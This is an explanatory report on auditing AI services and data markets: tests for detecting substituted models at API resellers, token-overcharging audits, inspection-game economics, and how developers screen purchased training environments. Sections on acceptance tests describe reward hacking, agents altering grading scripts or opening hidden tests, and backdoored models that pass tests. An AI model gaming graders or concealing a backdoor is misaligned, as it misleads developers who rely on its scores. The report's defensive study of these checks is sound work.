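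The researchers decline to apply their results to the 14 services they did not test. They chose the three they did test partly for popularity, and measured them only between September and December 2025. The 45.83% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often unofficial resellers cheat, and it excludes authorised cloud providers.

The researchers found no relation between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints. The sample is too small to rule one out, but a customer could not have relied on a higher price as a sign of better service.

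### Simple checks and equality tests

Asking the model what it is is the easiest check, but an unreliable one. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers usually include their family and developer but rarely their correct size, and never reliably indicate whether they have been quantised. A provider can also add a hidden instruction that makes Google's Gemma identify itself as Meta's Llama.

Benchmarks reveal large differences between models but miss many small ones. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, and a quantised copy scored 77.8%. Even different models can score alike on some benchmarks, so the result depends heavily on which benchmark the customer picks. One of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues audited seemed to be replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B. The two models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of graduate-level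 science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test that compares a provider's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Let x and x′ be answers from the trusted copy and y and y′ answers from the provider, all to the same prompt, and let k measure how similar two answers are. In the version that Cai and colleagues used, k counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The test statistic is

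MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average over many answers. If the provider uses the same model with the same settings, answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and the result is close to zero. To decide how far from zero is suspicious, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates.

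With an average of ten samples per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% to detect a range of changes to the model. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

Cai and colleagues found that the test was much weaker when a provider mixed models. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the quantised copy.

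### Why honest providers fail equality tests

A difference like the one Gao and colleagues found at 11 endpoints can arise even when the provider serves the named model. Providers choose a temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. They may also penalise repetition, exclude very unlikely words or add a default system prompt. Each of these choices changes the text customers receive, and many providers do not document them.

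The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the provider is honest and looks for evidence against it. An equality test uses the simple null hypothesis that the answers come from the named model with one particular group of settings. A fairer null hypothesis is that they come from the named model with some settings c in a set C of legitimate ones. This null hypothesis is composite because many distributions satisfy it. The auditor should reject it only if none of the legitimate settings can explain the answers.

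An audit can wrongly flag an honest seller if it considers only the named model's default settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited honest services that ran Qwen3.5-27B with nine different groups of settings. Comparing the answers only with the default settings wrongly flagged 68.6% of these audits. Allowing all nine groups as possible explanations reduced that to 1.4% on the same evidence.

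Collecting more data makes a simple test produce more false alarms. When Lu and colleagues quadrupled the number of tasks in six comparisons with open-weight models, the average share of honest audits wrongly flagged rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. A larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, including a harmless difference in settings.

Auditors also have to decide how much a model can change and still count as the named model. Lu and colleagues accept an official 8-bit copy but count a 4-bit copy as a substitute. Other auditors accept some 4-bit copies. Statistics cannot settle this, so a buyer who cares about precision needs the seller to specify it.

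### How API-TAIL works

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, designed a test around this composite null hypothesis. They observed that a change of settings shifts all of a provider's answers together, while occasional substitution adds a few answers that look odd for the named model. The auditor needs the named model's weights but only ordinary text from the provider, and proceeds as follows:

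1. Send the provider N different prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Run each answer through the named model and calculate how surprising the model finds it.
3. Find the temperature at which the answers, taken together, are about as surprising as they should be.
4. Count the answers that are still far too surprising at that temperature.
5. Compare the count with a threshold based on honest answers generated with many different settings.

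The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. At position t in an answer and temperature T, let s_t(T) be the actual token's surprisal, H_t(T) the average surprisal the model would expect there, and σ_t²(T) the variance. The score for the whole answer is

z(T) = Σ(s_t(T) − H_t(T)) / √(Σσ_t²(T)),

with both sums running over all the tokens. For example, if the model expects a total surprisal of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and the answer has a total of 58, then z is 18/5, or 3.6. Dividing by the standard deviation puts long and short answers on the same scale.

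The auditor then chooses the temperature T̂, between 0.30 and 1.80, that brings the sum of the N scores closest to zero. If an honest provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, its answers all look somewhat too surprising, and the fitted temperature corrects for that. A few answers from another model change the fitted temperature only slightly. In one experiment, replacing 10% of the answers raised its average from 0.50 to 0.57, so the substituted answers still stood out.

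Next, the auditor counts the outliers:

K = the number of answers with z(T̂) > 3.

Some honest settings, such as repetition penalties, also produce outliers that changing the temperature can't remove. Mei and colleagues therefore generated honest answers with 16 to 19 groups of settings for each experiment. They found the 95th percentile of K in simulated audits for each group and used the highest as the threshold τ. The auditor flags the provider if K is greater than τ, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below about 5% for every group included.

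With 200 requests, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 outliers. If a provider substitutes another model 10% of the time, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model. With a threshold of 7, the auditor needs at least eight outliers to detect the substitution, so the test can miss it if most of the substitute's answers are also typical of the named model.

### What API-TAIL catches and misses

Mei and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, limiting answers to 30 tokens in some tests and 400 in others. The main substitutes were an earlier Qwen release and a cheaper Gemma model.

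| Named model and answer length | Detection at 10% substitution, 200 requests | Same, 400 requests | Highest false-alarm rate, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 33% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 69% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

The researchers also tried other substitutes, for a total of 16 combinations of substitute, named model and answer length. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations. In the short-answer experiments, Gao's equality test and another earlier method had no power once the researchers set both methods' thresholds to allow for the same range of honest settings.

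API-TAIL detected one substitute at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. That substitute was the earlier release Qwen3.6-27B, served on the developer's own platform with long answers. When another provider served the same release, the test detected it 69% of the time with 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, so a substitute's settings can affect detection as much as which model it is.

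The false-alarm rates come from real answers by 26 endpoints, 17 for Qwen and nine for Gemma. Mei and colleagues classed these endpoints as honest based on their documentation and a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting, but could not be certain that all of them were. The detection rates come from simulated mixtures, in which the researchers generated answers with the named model and replaced some of them with real answers from the substitute. A real cheating provider would probably use less convenient settings for its honest answers.

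The test's results also depend on the range of settings used in calibration. When that range left out repetition and presence penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. It may therefore be best to ask a flagged provider about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

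Each audit of 200 requests cost between $0.007 and $0.155 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The prompts were ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, and each appeared only once, which should make an audit hard for a provider to recognise. The experiments covered older releases, cheaper models from the same family and models from other families, but not copies of the named model with a hidden trait added. A copy with a backdoor might go undetected because it produces nothing that the test counts.

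### Charging for tokens the model did not produce

A provider can deliver the right model and still overcharge. Most providers charge per token, but the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge. The customer sees the same word either way, and an identity test would not detect the overcharge.

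Overreporting tokens can also make an honest competitor look expensive. A provider that advertises a 20% lower price per token but reports 25% more tokens earns the same amount per answer, and probably attracts more customers.

One remedy is to make providers publish the probability of each token, since a model would rarely split "Damascus" into "Da", "ma", "s", "cus". Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case, but a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Using a simple algorithm and a small Llama model, they were able to inflate bills by up to 11.2% when the sampling settings allowed many unlikely tokens, but by only 0.28% under stricter settings.

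If a provider sets the price of a text by adding up a price for each token, it can gain by misreporting how the text was divided into tokens, unless every possible division costs the same. One possible division is into single characters, so removing the incentive to misreport requires the price of a text to equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters cost the same, the provider has to charge per character.

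A provider can set its price per character by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At $25 per million tokens and an average of four characters per token, that gives $6.25 per million characters. The provider's average profit margin stays about the same, but some answers become unprofitable. In the Llama experiments, 6–8% of answers did, often those in languages other than English, which tend to have more tokens per character.

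Charging per character does not stop a provider from making its model wordier. It also does little to protect customers who pay for hidden reasoning, because they can't count its characters either.

If pricing stays per token, an auditor can test the reported counts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, have the auditor estimate how many tokens the model would use on average for each answer's text. Let E_i be the reported number minus this estimate for answer i. Starting from M_0 = 1, the auditor updates a running total of the evidence,

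M_i = M_{i−1}(1 + λ_i E_i),

where λ_i sets how much weight the answer gets. For an honest provider, E_i averages zero and M has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can check after every answer and stop as soon as it does. In experiments with open-weight models, the auditor caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which an auditor can calculate from published weights but would have to obtain from the developer of a closed model.

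### Closed models

API-TAIL has the same limitation, since an auditor needs the weights to calculate how surprising an answer is. For a closed model, the best available reference is usually the developer's own API, which the auditor can compare with a reseller's.

This comparison can be cheap. Miao and colleagues ask both endpoints to choose from short lists of numbers, letters or colours, because models favour different options even when told to choose at random. They ask the reseller five such questions, 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of choices differ by more than chance, and a formula combines the five results. For the four models whose costs they estimated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct more than 99.5% of the time when the reseller used either the named model or a single substitute throughout. The auditor also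 needs 5,000 answers from the official API, which cost $0.06 to $0.96 and can be reused.

Those success rates apply when the reseller keeps the reference settings. The test flagged DeepSeek's Flash model in at least 99% of audits when it was instructed to answer directly, in lower case or in a particular data format, although the model had not changed. The test also repeats five odd questions 50 times each, so a dishonest reseller could easily recognise the pattern and send only those questions to the real model.

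Lu and colleagues address both problems for coding agents, which read, write and run code for a developer. Their auditor gives the agent ordinary programming tasks and some separate questions, and records how it works as well as what it writes. The auditor also runs the real model with each legitimate group of settings, and rejects the provider's claim only if no group fits all the evidence. For each of the five closed models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, this method could catch at least 98% of full substitutions without rejecting any honest claim. It did worst on Devstral, an open-weight model, where it missed many blends of the named model with its predecessor.

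The reference still has to be genuine. Lu and colleagues reached the closed models through a commercial gateway, so their results for those models depend on the gateway having served the models it named. The auditor must also know the legitimate settings, and only the developer of a closed model has the full list.

A customer who buys directly from the developer has no independent reference for comparison. If the developer replaced a model with a smaller one under the same name, resellers would pass on the smaller one too, so comparing their versions with the official API would not reveal the change. The customer could save the answers from its pre-purchase tests and repeat the prompts later. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the developer had swapped the model or only adjusted its settings. To learn which model had run, the customer would need evidence from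 the developer's side, such as a signed record from secure hardware.

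## How much testing is worth paying for, and how does it change the price?

Every test of a dataset, a model or an API service costs something and sometimes gives wrong results. A buyer has to weigh the cost against the test's effects, including its effects on the price the buyer can afford to pay and on which sellers find it worthwhile to stay in the market. The calculation is simplest when sellers can't change what they deliver in response to the test.

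### A test the seller cannot react to

In the earlier dataset example, a clean dataset is worth 100 to a developer and costs 60 to make. A tainted one is worth minus 50 and costs 10. If 40% of datasets are tainted, a random one is worth 40 on average, so clean suppliers leave and the market closes.

Suppose the developer tests every dataset before paying, using a test with a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 datasets, 80 of the 400 tainted ones and 570 of the 600 clean ones pass. About 12% of the 650 that pass are therefore tainted, and the developer can pay up to 100 − 150 × 0.123, or about 81.5, for each of them. A clean supplier sells 95% of the time, which brings in 77.5 on average and leaves a profit of 17.5, so clean suppliers return.

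This is an application of Bayes' rule. If q is the tainted share before the test, s the power and f the false-alarm rate, the tainted share among datasets that pass is

t = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

The formula also gives the minimum power needed to reopen the market. If a rejected clean dataset earns nothing, clean suppliers need 0.95 × P to be at least 60, so the price P must be at least 63.2. The developer will pay that only if t is at most (100 − 63.2)/150, or about 0.246. With q = 0.4 and f = 0.05, solving for s gives a power of about 54%. If suppliers could sell wrongly rejected datasets elsewhere for 60 each, a power of 48% would be enough.

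| Power (false-alarm rate 5%) | Tainted share among passes | Highest price | Clean supplier's profit | Tainted supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 61.0, if clean suppliers stayed | −2.0, so they leave | No sales |
| 65% | 20% | 70.4 | 6.9 | 14.6 |
| 80% | 12% | 81.5 | 17.5 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 3% | 94.9 | 30.2 | −5.3 |

At a power of 65%, tainted suppliers still earn more than clean ones, so new suppliers would do better by selling tainted data. At 80%, clean suppliers earn more. Above 90%, making tainted datasets loses money even at a price of 100, because fewer than one in ten would sell.

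*Information and the Market for Lemons* (Levin, 2001) studies a more general version of Akerlof's market and finds that sharing sellers' private information with buyers always improves trade if demand falls as the price rises. Better information for sellers can increase or reduce trade.

Developers don't yet have reliable numbers to put into the formula, because studies such as AuditBench did not measure false alarms.

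### What the test is worth

With the 80% test, the datasets that pass are worth 53 per dataset tested (0.57 × 100 − 0.08 × 50). Making a dataset costs 40 on average, so the test creates a gain of 13 per dataset in a market that would otherwise be closed. If developers pay for testing and offer lower prices to cover it, clean suppliers will stay as long as a test costs less than about 12.

The value of a better test depends on whether the market is already open. If it is, each extra percentage point of power is worth 0.2 per dataset, because it stops four more tainted datasets per 1,000 and each would have cost the developer 50. Raising power from 53% to 54% is worth almost 8, because it reopens the market. But nearly all of that gain would go to tainted suppliers, since clean ones would barely cover their costs. More tainted suppliers would then have a reason to enter, and the market could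 soon close again.

False alarms matter too, because they reduce the income of the clean suppliers the test is meant to bring back. With the test's power fixed at 80%, these suppliers leave once the false-alarm rate passes about 23%.

### When a rejected seller can try someone else

A supplier can offer a rejected dataset to another developer, who may not know about the rejection. The analysis so far has assumed that rejected datasets leave the market. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (Akkar, 2025) studies a seller who visits buyers one at a time, in private, until one accepts. Adding buyers adds information about the good, but it also gives each buyer more reason to worry that others have already rejected it.

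The effect is large in the dataset example. Suppose several developers run tests with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, their tests make independent mistakes, and suppliers visit them in random order. With two developers, a tainted dataset has a 36% chance of passing at least one test, and the price falls from 81.5 to about 71. With three, the price falls to about 63, and with four the market closes. If the second developer knew that the first had rejected a dataset, it would refuse to buy that dataset even if it passed the second test, because 69% of datasets that failed the first test and passed the second would be tainted.

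Akkar proves that as the number of buyers grows, the gains from trade eventually fall to what they would be with no information, unless some test results can be almost conclusive evidence of quality. A pass in the dataset example is far from conclusive, since a clean dataset is less than five times as likely to pass as a tainted one.

Akkar also finds that a further check on goods a buyer would otherwise accept raises the total gains from trade. A further check that leads the buyer to accept goods it would otherwise reject can lower those gains, because other buyers may have rejected the same goods for good reason. A developer with money for a second round of tests may therefore add more to the total gains by rechecking datasets that passed than by retesting those it rejected.

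### A seller who reacts to the chance of a test

In the example, tests with a power of 95% would drive tainted suppliers out of the market. Developers would then have little reason to keep paying for tests, but if they stopped, tainted suppliers would return. Predicting how often suppliers cheat and developers test therefore requires a model in which both sides choose what to do.

In *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which a seller advertises several models of different quality, each at its own price, and a buyer orders one. The seller decides which model to deliver, and the buyer decides whether to test it before paying. The buyer pays only if it accepts the model, and it automatically accepts a model it hasn't tested.

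In principle the seller could deliver any model on its list. Li and colleagues show that it will deliver either the ordered model or the worst one, because each further improvement in quality takes much more training data than the last. The outcome therefore depends on the following quantities:

- U_r and U_1 are what the ordered model and the worst model are worth to the buyer.
- C_r and C_1 are what these models cost the seller, which bears the cost only if the buyer accepts.
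- p is the price of the ordered model, and k is the cost of a test.
- a_r and a_1 are the chances that the ordered model and the worst model pass.

The chances of passing come from the test itself. If a model gets a share α of items right and the buyer requires at least θ correct answers out of T, the model passes with probability

a = Σ (T choose i) αⁱ(1 − α)^(T−i),

where the sum runs from i = θ to T. A larger test separates the two models better, and a higher pass mark θ rejects more of both.

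For a price that is no higher than U_r, Li and colleagues find three possible outcomes:

- **Testing is too expensive.** The most a test can save the buyer is p − U_1, the loss from paying the full price for the worst model. If k is higher than that, the buyer never tests and the seller always cheats.
- **Testing is affordable but ineffective.** The seller still earns at least as much by cheating when the buyer tests every delivery, because (p − C_1)a_1 is no lower than (p − C_r)a_r at any pass mark strict enough to justify the cost. The seller always cheats, and the buyer would reject whatever arrives.
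- **Testing is effective.** A test saves more than it costs when the seller cheats, and a seller who expects a test does better by being honest. Neither side can then settle on one choice. If the seller were always honest, the buyer would stop testing, and the seller would start cheating.

In the last case, both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. The seller cheats with probability

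x = [(1 − a_r)(U_r − p) + k] / [(1 − a_1)(p − U_1) + (1 − a_r)(U_r − p)],

and the buyer tests with probability

y = (C_r − C_1) / [(1 − a_1)(p − C_1) − (1 − a_r)(p − C_r)].

The first formula comes from the buyer's decision whether to test. Testing saves the buyer p − U_1 when it rejects a bad model, but costs k plus the gain lost when it rejects a good one. At the cheating rate x, the average saving equals the average cost. The second formula likewise equates the money the seller saves by cheating with what it would lose in sales.

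Suppose that the good model is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 25, the bad one is worth 20 and costs 5, and the price is 60. A test costs 4, and passes 95% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Then

x = (0.05 × 40 + 4) / (0.9 × 40 + 0.05 × 40) = 6/38 ≈ 16%,

y = 20 / (0.9 × 55 − 0.05 × 35) = 20/47.75 ≈ 42%.

If the test costs 12 instead of 4, the seller cheats about 37% of the time. The buyer still tests 42% of the time, because the test's cost does not appear in the formula for y. This calculation keeps the test fixed. In the full model, the buyer also sets a stricter pass mark when testing costs more.

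Both sides are worse off when the buyer can't see which model the seller chose. An honest sale without a test would give the buyer 40 and the seller 35. When the choice is hidden and a test costs 4, they get 27.4 and 34.3 on average. Testing accounts for only 1.7 of the buyer's loss of 12.6, since the buyer tests less than half the time. Most of the rest comes from accepting bad models. The seller gains nothing by cheating, because a buyer who suspects cheating tests more often and sometimes rejects good models.

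A cheaper test therefore saves the buyer more than the reduction in the testing bill, because the seller also cheats less. In this example, each unit off the cost of a test is worth about 2.1 to the buyer. Reducing the bad model's chance of passing from 10% to 5% is worth only 0.6, while eliminating false alarms is worth 3.7. The risk of rejecting a good model by mistake makes the buyer more reluctant to test, and the seller takes advantage of this.

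Li and colleagues also calculated payoffs for five image classifiers trained on 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, with accuracies from 85.90% to 95.29%. When testing was free, about 300 test pictures were enough to give the buyer nearly the same payoff as seeing each model's quality directly. Buyers who care about accuracy can therefore learn it from a few hundred labelled examples.

### How a low price can make a test useless

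Li and colleagues describe a "trading trap" with two models for sale. The worse one is worth 11 to the buyer and costs 9, while the better one is worth 1,000 and costs 10. A test costs 0.0001. The buyer does best to order the worse model, even though the better one looks like a bargain.

Suppose the buyer orders the better model for 10 and receives the worse one. The buyer still gains 1 by keeping the worse model, so it would never reject the delivery and has no reason to test. The seller can predict this, so it always cheats. The buyer therefore orders the worse model openly for 9 and gains 2 instead of 1, although it would have gained 990 from an honest sale of the better model.

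A price that is only slightly too low causes a milder version of the problem. In the worked case with a test cost of 4, changing only the price gives these results:

| Price | Seller cheats | Buyer tests | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 90% | 22.0 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 33% | 65% | 33.3 | 14.5 |
| 60 | 16% | 42% | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| 90 | 7% | 27% | 4.3 | 64.1 |

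Negotiating the price down from 40 to 30 leaves both the buyer and the seller worse off. At the lower price, the seller earns only 5 from an honest sale, so it risks little by cheating. The buyer also loses less by accepting a bad model, so a test is worth running only if the seller cheats more often.

There is also a limit on how high the price can go. The buyer will order the better model only if

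k ≤ (a_r − a_1)(U_r − p)(p − U_1) / (U_r − U_1).

The highest price that satisfies this condition is about 95 if the test costs 4 and about 82 if it costs 12, compared with 100 if the buyer could see the quality. The right-hand side is largest when the price is halfway between U_1 and U_r, so no price satisfies the condition if the test costs more than (a_r − a_1)(U_r − U_1)/4. Here the limit is 17, although the two models differ in value by 80.

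The trap depends on rejection being the buyer's only remedy. If the buyer could prove the substitution and recover part of the price while keeping the model, a cheap test could be worth running even at a price of 10.

### Fines and fixed testing rates

The model trade is an inspection game, in which one side can break a rule and the other can pay to check. Theorists developed these games in the 1960s for arms control, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

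Harsher penalties may not reduce cheating. The seller's cheating rate depends only on the buyer's values and costs, so fining the seller doesn't change it. Suppose a seller caught delivering the bad model pays the government a fine of 50. In the worked case at a price of 60, the buyer would then test 22% of the time instead of 42%, and the seller would still cheat 16% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties", but also cites laboratory experiments in which offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. If the fine went to the buyer instead, the buyer would gain more from testing, and cheating would fall to about 7%.

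A buyer can do even better by committing to a testing rate. Li and colleagues assume that the buyer and seller choose at the same time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) instead considers an inspector who announces a rate in advance and uses a random device to decide when to inspect. The rate is the same as when both sides choose at once, but the inspected party now obeys the rule. In the worked case, a buyer committed to testing 42% of deliveries, or slightly more, would always receive the good model. The buyer's average gain would rise from 27.4 to 37.5, while the seller's would stay about the same.

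A buyer who expects the seller to be honest every time would rather save the 4 than keep the promise to test, so the seller needs some way to check that the buyer really makes the random draws and runs the tests they call for. A developer with many purchases could let an outside party make the draws.

Committing is also less straightforward when the buyer can adjust payments. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers an organisation that uses a language model to write code and inspects, for example, a random 10% of the modules that pass a first check. If the organisation can choose both the inspection rate and the payments, there is no best policy, because it can always save money by inspecting less often and paying proportionally more for the outcomes it inspects. In practice, a limit on payments would stop this.

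### A trait that does not affect the test

Li and colleagues define quality in their game as the share of test items a model gets right. They do not discuss hidden traits, but their formulas can also describe such traits. Suppose the bad model is a copy of the good one with a backdoor, and the test never includes the trigger. Both models then pass equally often, so a_1 equals a_r.

A test deters cheating only if (p − C_1)a_1 is less than (p − C_r)a_r. If both versions are equally likely to pass (a_1 = a_r) and the bad version costs the seller less, the test can't deter cheating. Raising the pass mark or running a larger test of the same kind makes no difference. The seller always delivers the bad version, so the buyer should pay nothing for the test. A buyer who expects this won't order the better version at any price that covers its cost. In the worked case, this prevents a sale that would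 have created 75 of value (100 minus 25).

The bad version might cost less to make because the seller skipped safety checks or used cheaper data. A payment from someone who wants the backdoor installed would have the same effect as a lower cost. If the trait is accidental and saves the seller nothing, the seller has no reason to prefer the bad version, and the game doesn't apply. Even then, a test whose power equals its false-alarm rate is useless, because Bayes' rule leaves the tainted share unchanged.

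A test that detects the trait only occasionally may not help either. At a price of 60, the seller earns 55 on a bad model and 35 on a good one. If the buyer tests every delivery and good models pass 95% of the time, cheating still pays unless the test rejects at least 40% of bad models.

Testing can also fail to detect overcharging. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) studies services that generate several lines of reasoning for one question and take the most common answer. The customer pays for each line, and the provider promises to stop according to a fixed rule. A dishonest provider can generate extra lines and reorder them so that they all appear necessary. Its reports can then have exactly the same statistical pattern as an honest provider's, so even the most powerful audit can't reliably detect the overcharging.

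The collapse of trade depends partly on the seller choosing what to deliver after the buyer orders. In *A Scent of Lemon*, the seller sets the price of a good whose quality the buyer sees only through a noisy private signal. Some high-quality goods still sell in that model even as the signal becomes uninformative. Hidden quality may therefore harm trade less when the seller can't swap the good after the order.

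### Repeat business, rival sellers and late discovery

The game of Li and colleagues covers a single sale by one seller. With repeat business, a buyer can compare providers and reward the better ones. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, design a scheme for a customer who sends many requests to several language-model providers:

1. The customer sends each provider a batch of requests and measures the average value of the answers minus their price.
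2. It gives most of the remaining requests to the best provider, which must keep delivering at least as much value as the runner-up did. The customer checks the running average and stops if it falls too low.
3. It ends with some requests that it does not check, as a reward for good behaviour earlier. Providers can use their cheapest model and inflate their bills on these.

If the best provider's honest service is worth 10 per request and the runner-up's is worth 8, the customer gets close to 8 per request in the long run. The best provider keeps the difference because the customer can only threaten to switch to the runner-up. Cao and colleagues prove that no scheme of this type can guarantee the full 10. The scheme assumes that the customer can judge the value of each answer. A provider whose model had a backdoor could pass every check until someone used the trigger.

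Competition can also make buyers less strict. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) considers sellers who choose their quality and sell at a fixed price, while the buyer sees only noisy signals of quality. A lone seller would cut quality if the buyer always bought, so the buyer has to reject some goods even when it expects them to be acceptable. With more sellers, a low-quality good is less likely to have the best signal among the goods offered. The buyer can then accept weaker signals without encouraging sellers to cut quality, so more sales are completed. If competition is strong enough, quality rises as well. But if the signals are too noisy, no number of sellers leads to trade, so competition can't replace a test that detects the trait.

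The threat of losing future business is weaker when a trait surfaces late. For the earlier supplier that sells a dataset every quarter, a 14% chance of being traced at once was enough to deter cheating. If tracing takes two years, the supplier makes eight more sales first, and the future profits it stands to lose fall from 360 to about 155. Since cheating saves it 50, the chance of being traced would have to be above 32% to deter cheating. A supplier that planned to leave the business within those two years would have no future sales to lose.

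## How do buyers of training data screen their suppliers today?

AI developers publish little about how they check the data they buy. The best evidence is about training environments, which Barber and Denain investigated for the research group Epoch AI in 2026. They interviewed 18 people at leading AI developers, smaller labs and start-ups that build environments, half in calls and half by text or email. Many of those quoted sell environments and have a commercial interest in describing quality control as difficult. The interviews show what buyers look for, but not how often environments fail or how many bad ones get through.

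### What environments cost

Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Several interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, although a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A faithful copy of a product such as Slack, where a model can practise many different tasks, can cost about $300,000.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task. A developer that trains on a useless $500 task would waste about $2,900 and might also harm its model. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to test tasks before training on them.

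Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Exclusivity hides a developer's training priorities from competitors, but it also means no other buyer has tried the product. ChinaTalk's November 2026 article *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes reports that Chinese labs buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products are good. A buyer who follows another can do less testing, but also gets any fault the first buyer missed.

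### Acceptance tests

Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that the most important criterion is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the fix in a later version of the code that the vendor forgot to remove.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the AI developer Reflection's checks in unusual detail. Reflection gathered several million tasks from vendors, open collections and its own production, and kept nearly one million. The table combines Reflection's checks with those that Barber and Denain's interviewees described.

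| Test | Defect it catches | Would it reveal a hidden trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate above 0% and below 100% | Tasks too hard or too easy to teach the model anything | No |
| At least one success in 64 or 128 attempts | Tasks that may be impossible | No |
| Blind solve by a second expert | Impossible or badly explained tasks | No |
| Reference solution scores 1 and an empty attempt scores 0 | Broken graders | No |
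| An agent tries to cheat | Graders that reward wrong solutions | No, but it can remove a known cause of one |
| Reading transcripts | Cheating, missing tools and misleading instructions | Only if the trait appears during the task |

The pass rate matters because common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. The model learns from the difference between each attempt's score and the average score. When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, these differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

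Requiring a minimum number of successes helps to separate hard tasks from impossible ones, but it can exclude solvable tasks. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that it fails all 64 attempts is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. With 128 attempts, the chance is about 8%. A buyer can still keep a task that the model always fails if a second expert solves it without seeing the answer, which is called a blind solve.

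A single success can also mislead the buyer, because the model may have passed without solving the task. Reflection therefore had a language model check successful attempts for reward hacking and for faults in the environment. Reflection also built an adversarial agent, gave it a list of known tricks and told it to get full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection discarded every command-line task on which the agent succeeded.

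Reports and spreadsheets are harder to check because they have no simple right answer. For these, Reflection used one model to judge whether the work met the written scoring criteria and another to judge whether it achieved its professional purpose. When the two judgments differed, the criteria might have a gap that a model could exploit.

Developers can also partly automate reading transcripts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another model, describes audits of the commands an agent ran, the outputs it received and the solution it submitted. The developers looked for agents that retrieved leaked answers, opened hidden tests or altered the grading scripts, and excluded confirmed cases from training.

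Checks for cheating matter because an exploitable grader can both make scores inaccurate and give a model a hidden trait that appears well outside the purchased task. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reward hacks learned in coding environments can lead to broader misalignment, including sabotage.

Training can have other side effects even when the grader is sound. The business-skills training of Claude Opus 4.7 might have passed every test in the table, because those tests only check whether a model can learn the task and whether the grader scores it correctly. A buyer would need to run a trial fine-tune to find such effects.

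Some buyers train models on purchased data to evaluate it. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade, reports that model developers now calculate the return on their purchases, run ablations, which compare training with and without a dataset, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Like any pilot run, an ablation reveals a hidden trait only if the developer measures the relevant behaviour.

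### How many bad tasks pass

The best measurements of faulty graders come from open collections rather than vendors' products. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, each with tests to check solutions. A model wrote code intended to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran this code and the correct solution to see whether they behaved differently.

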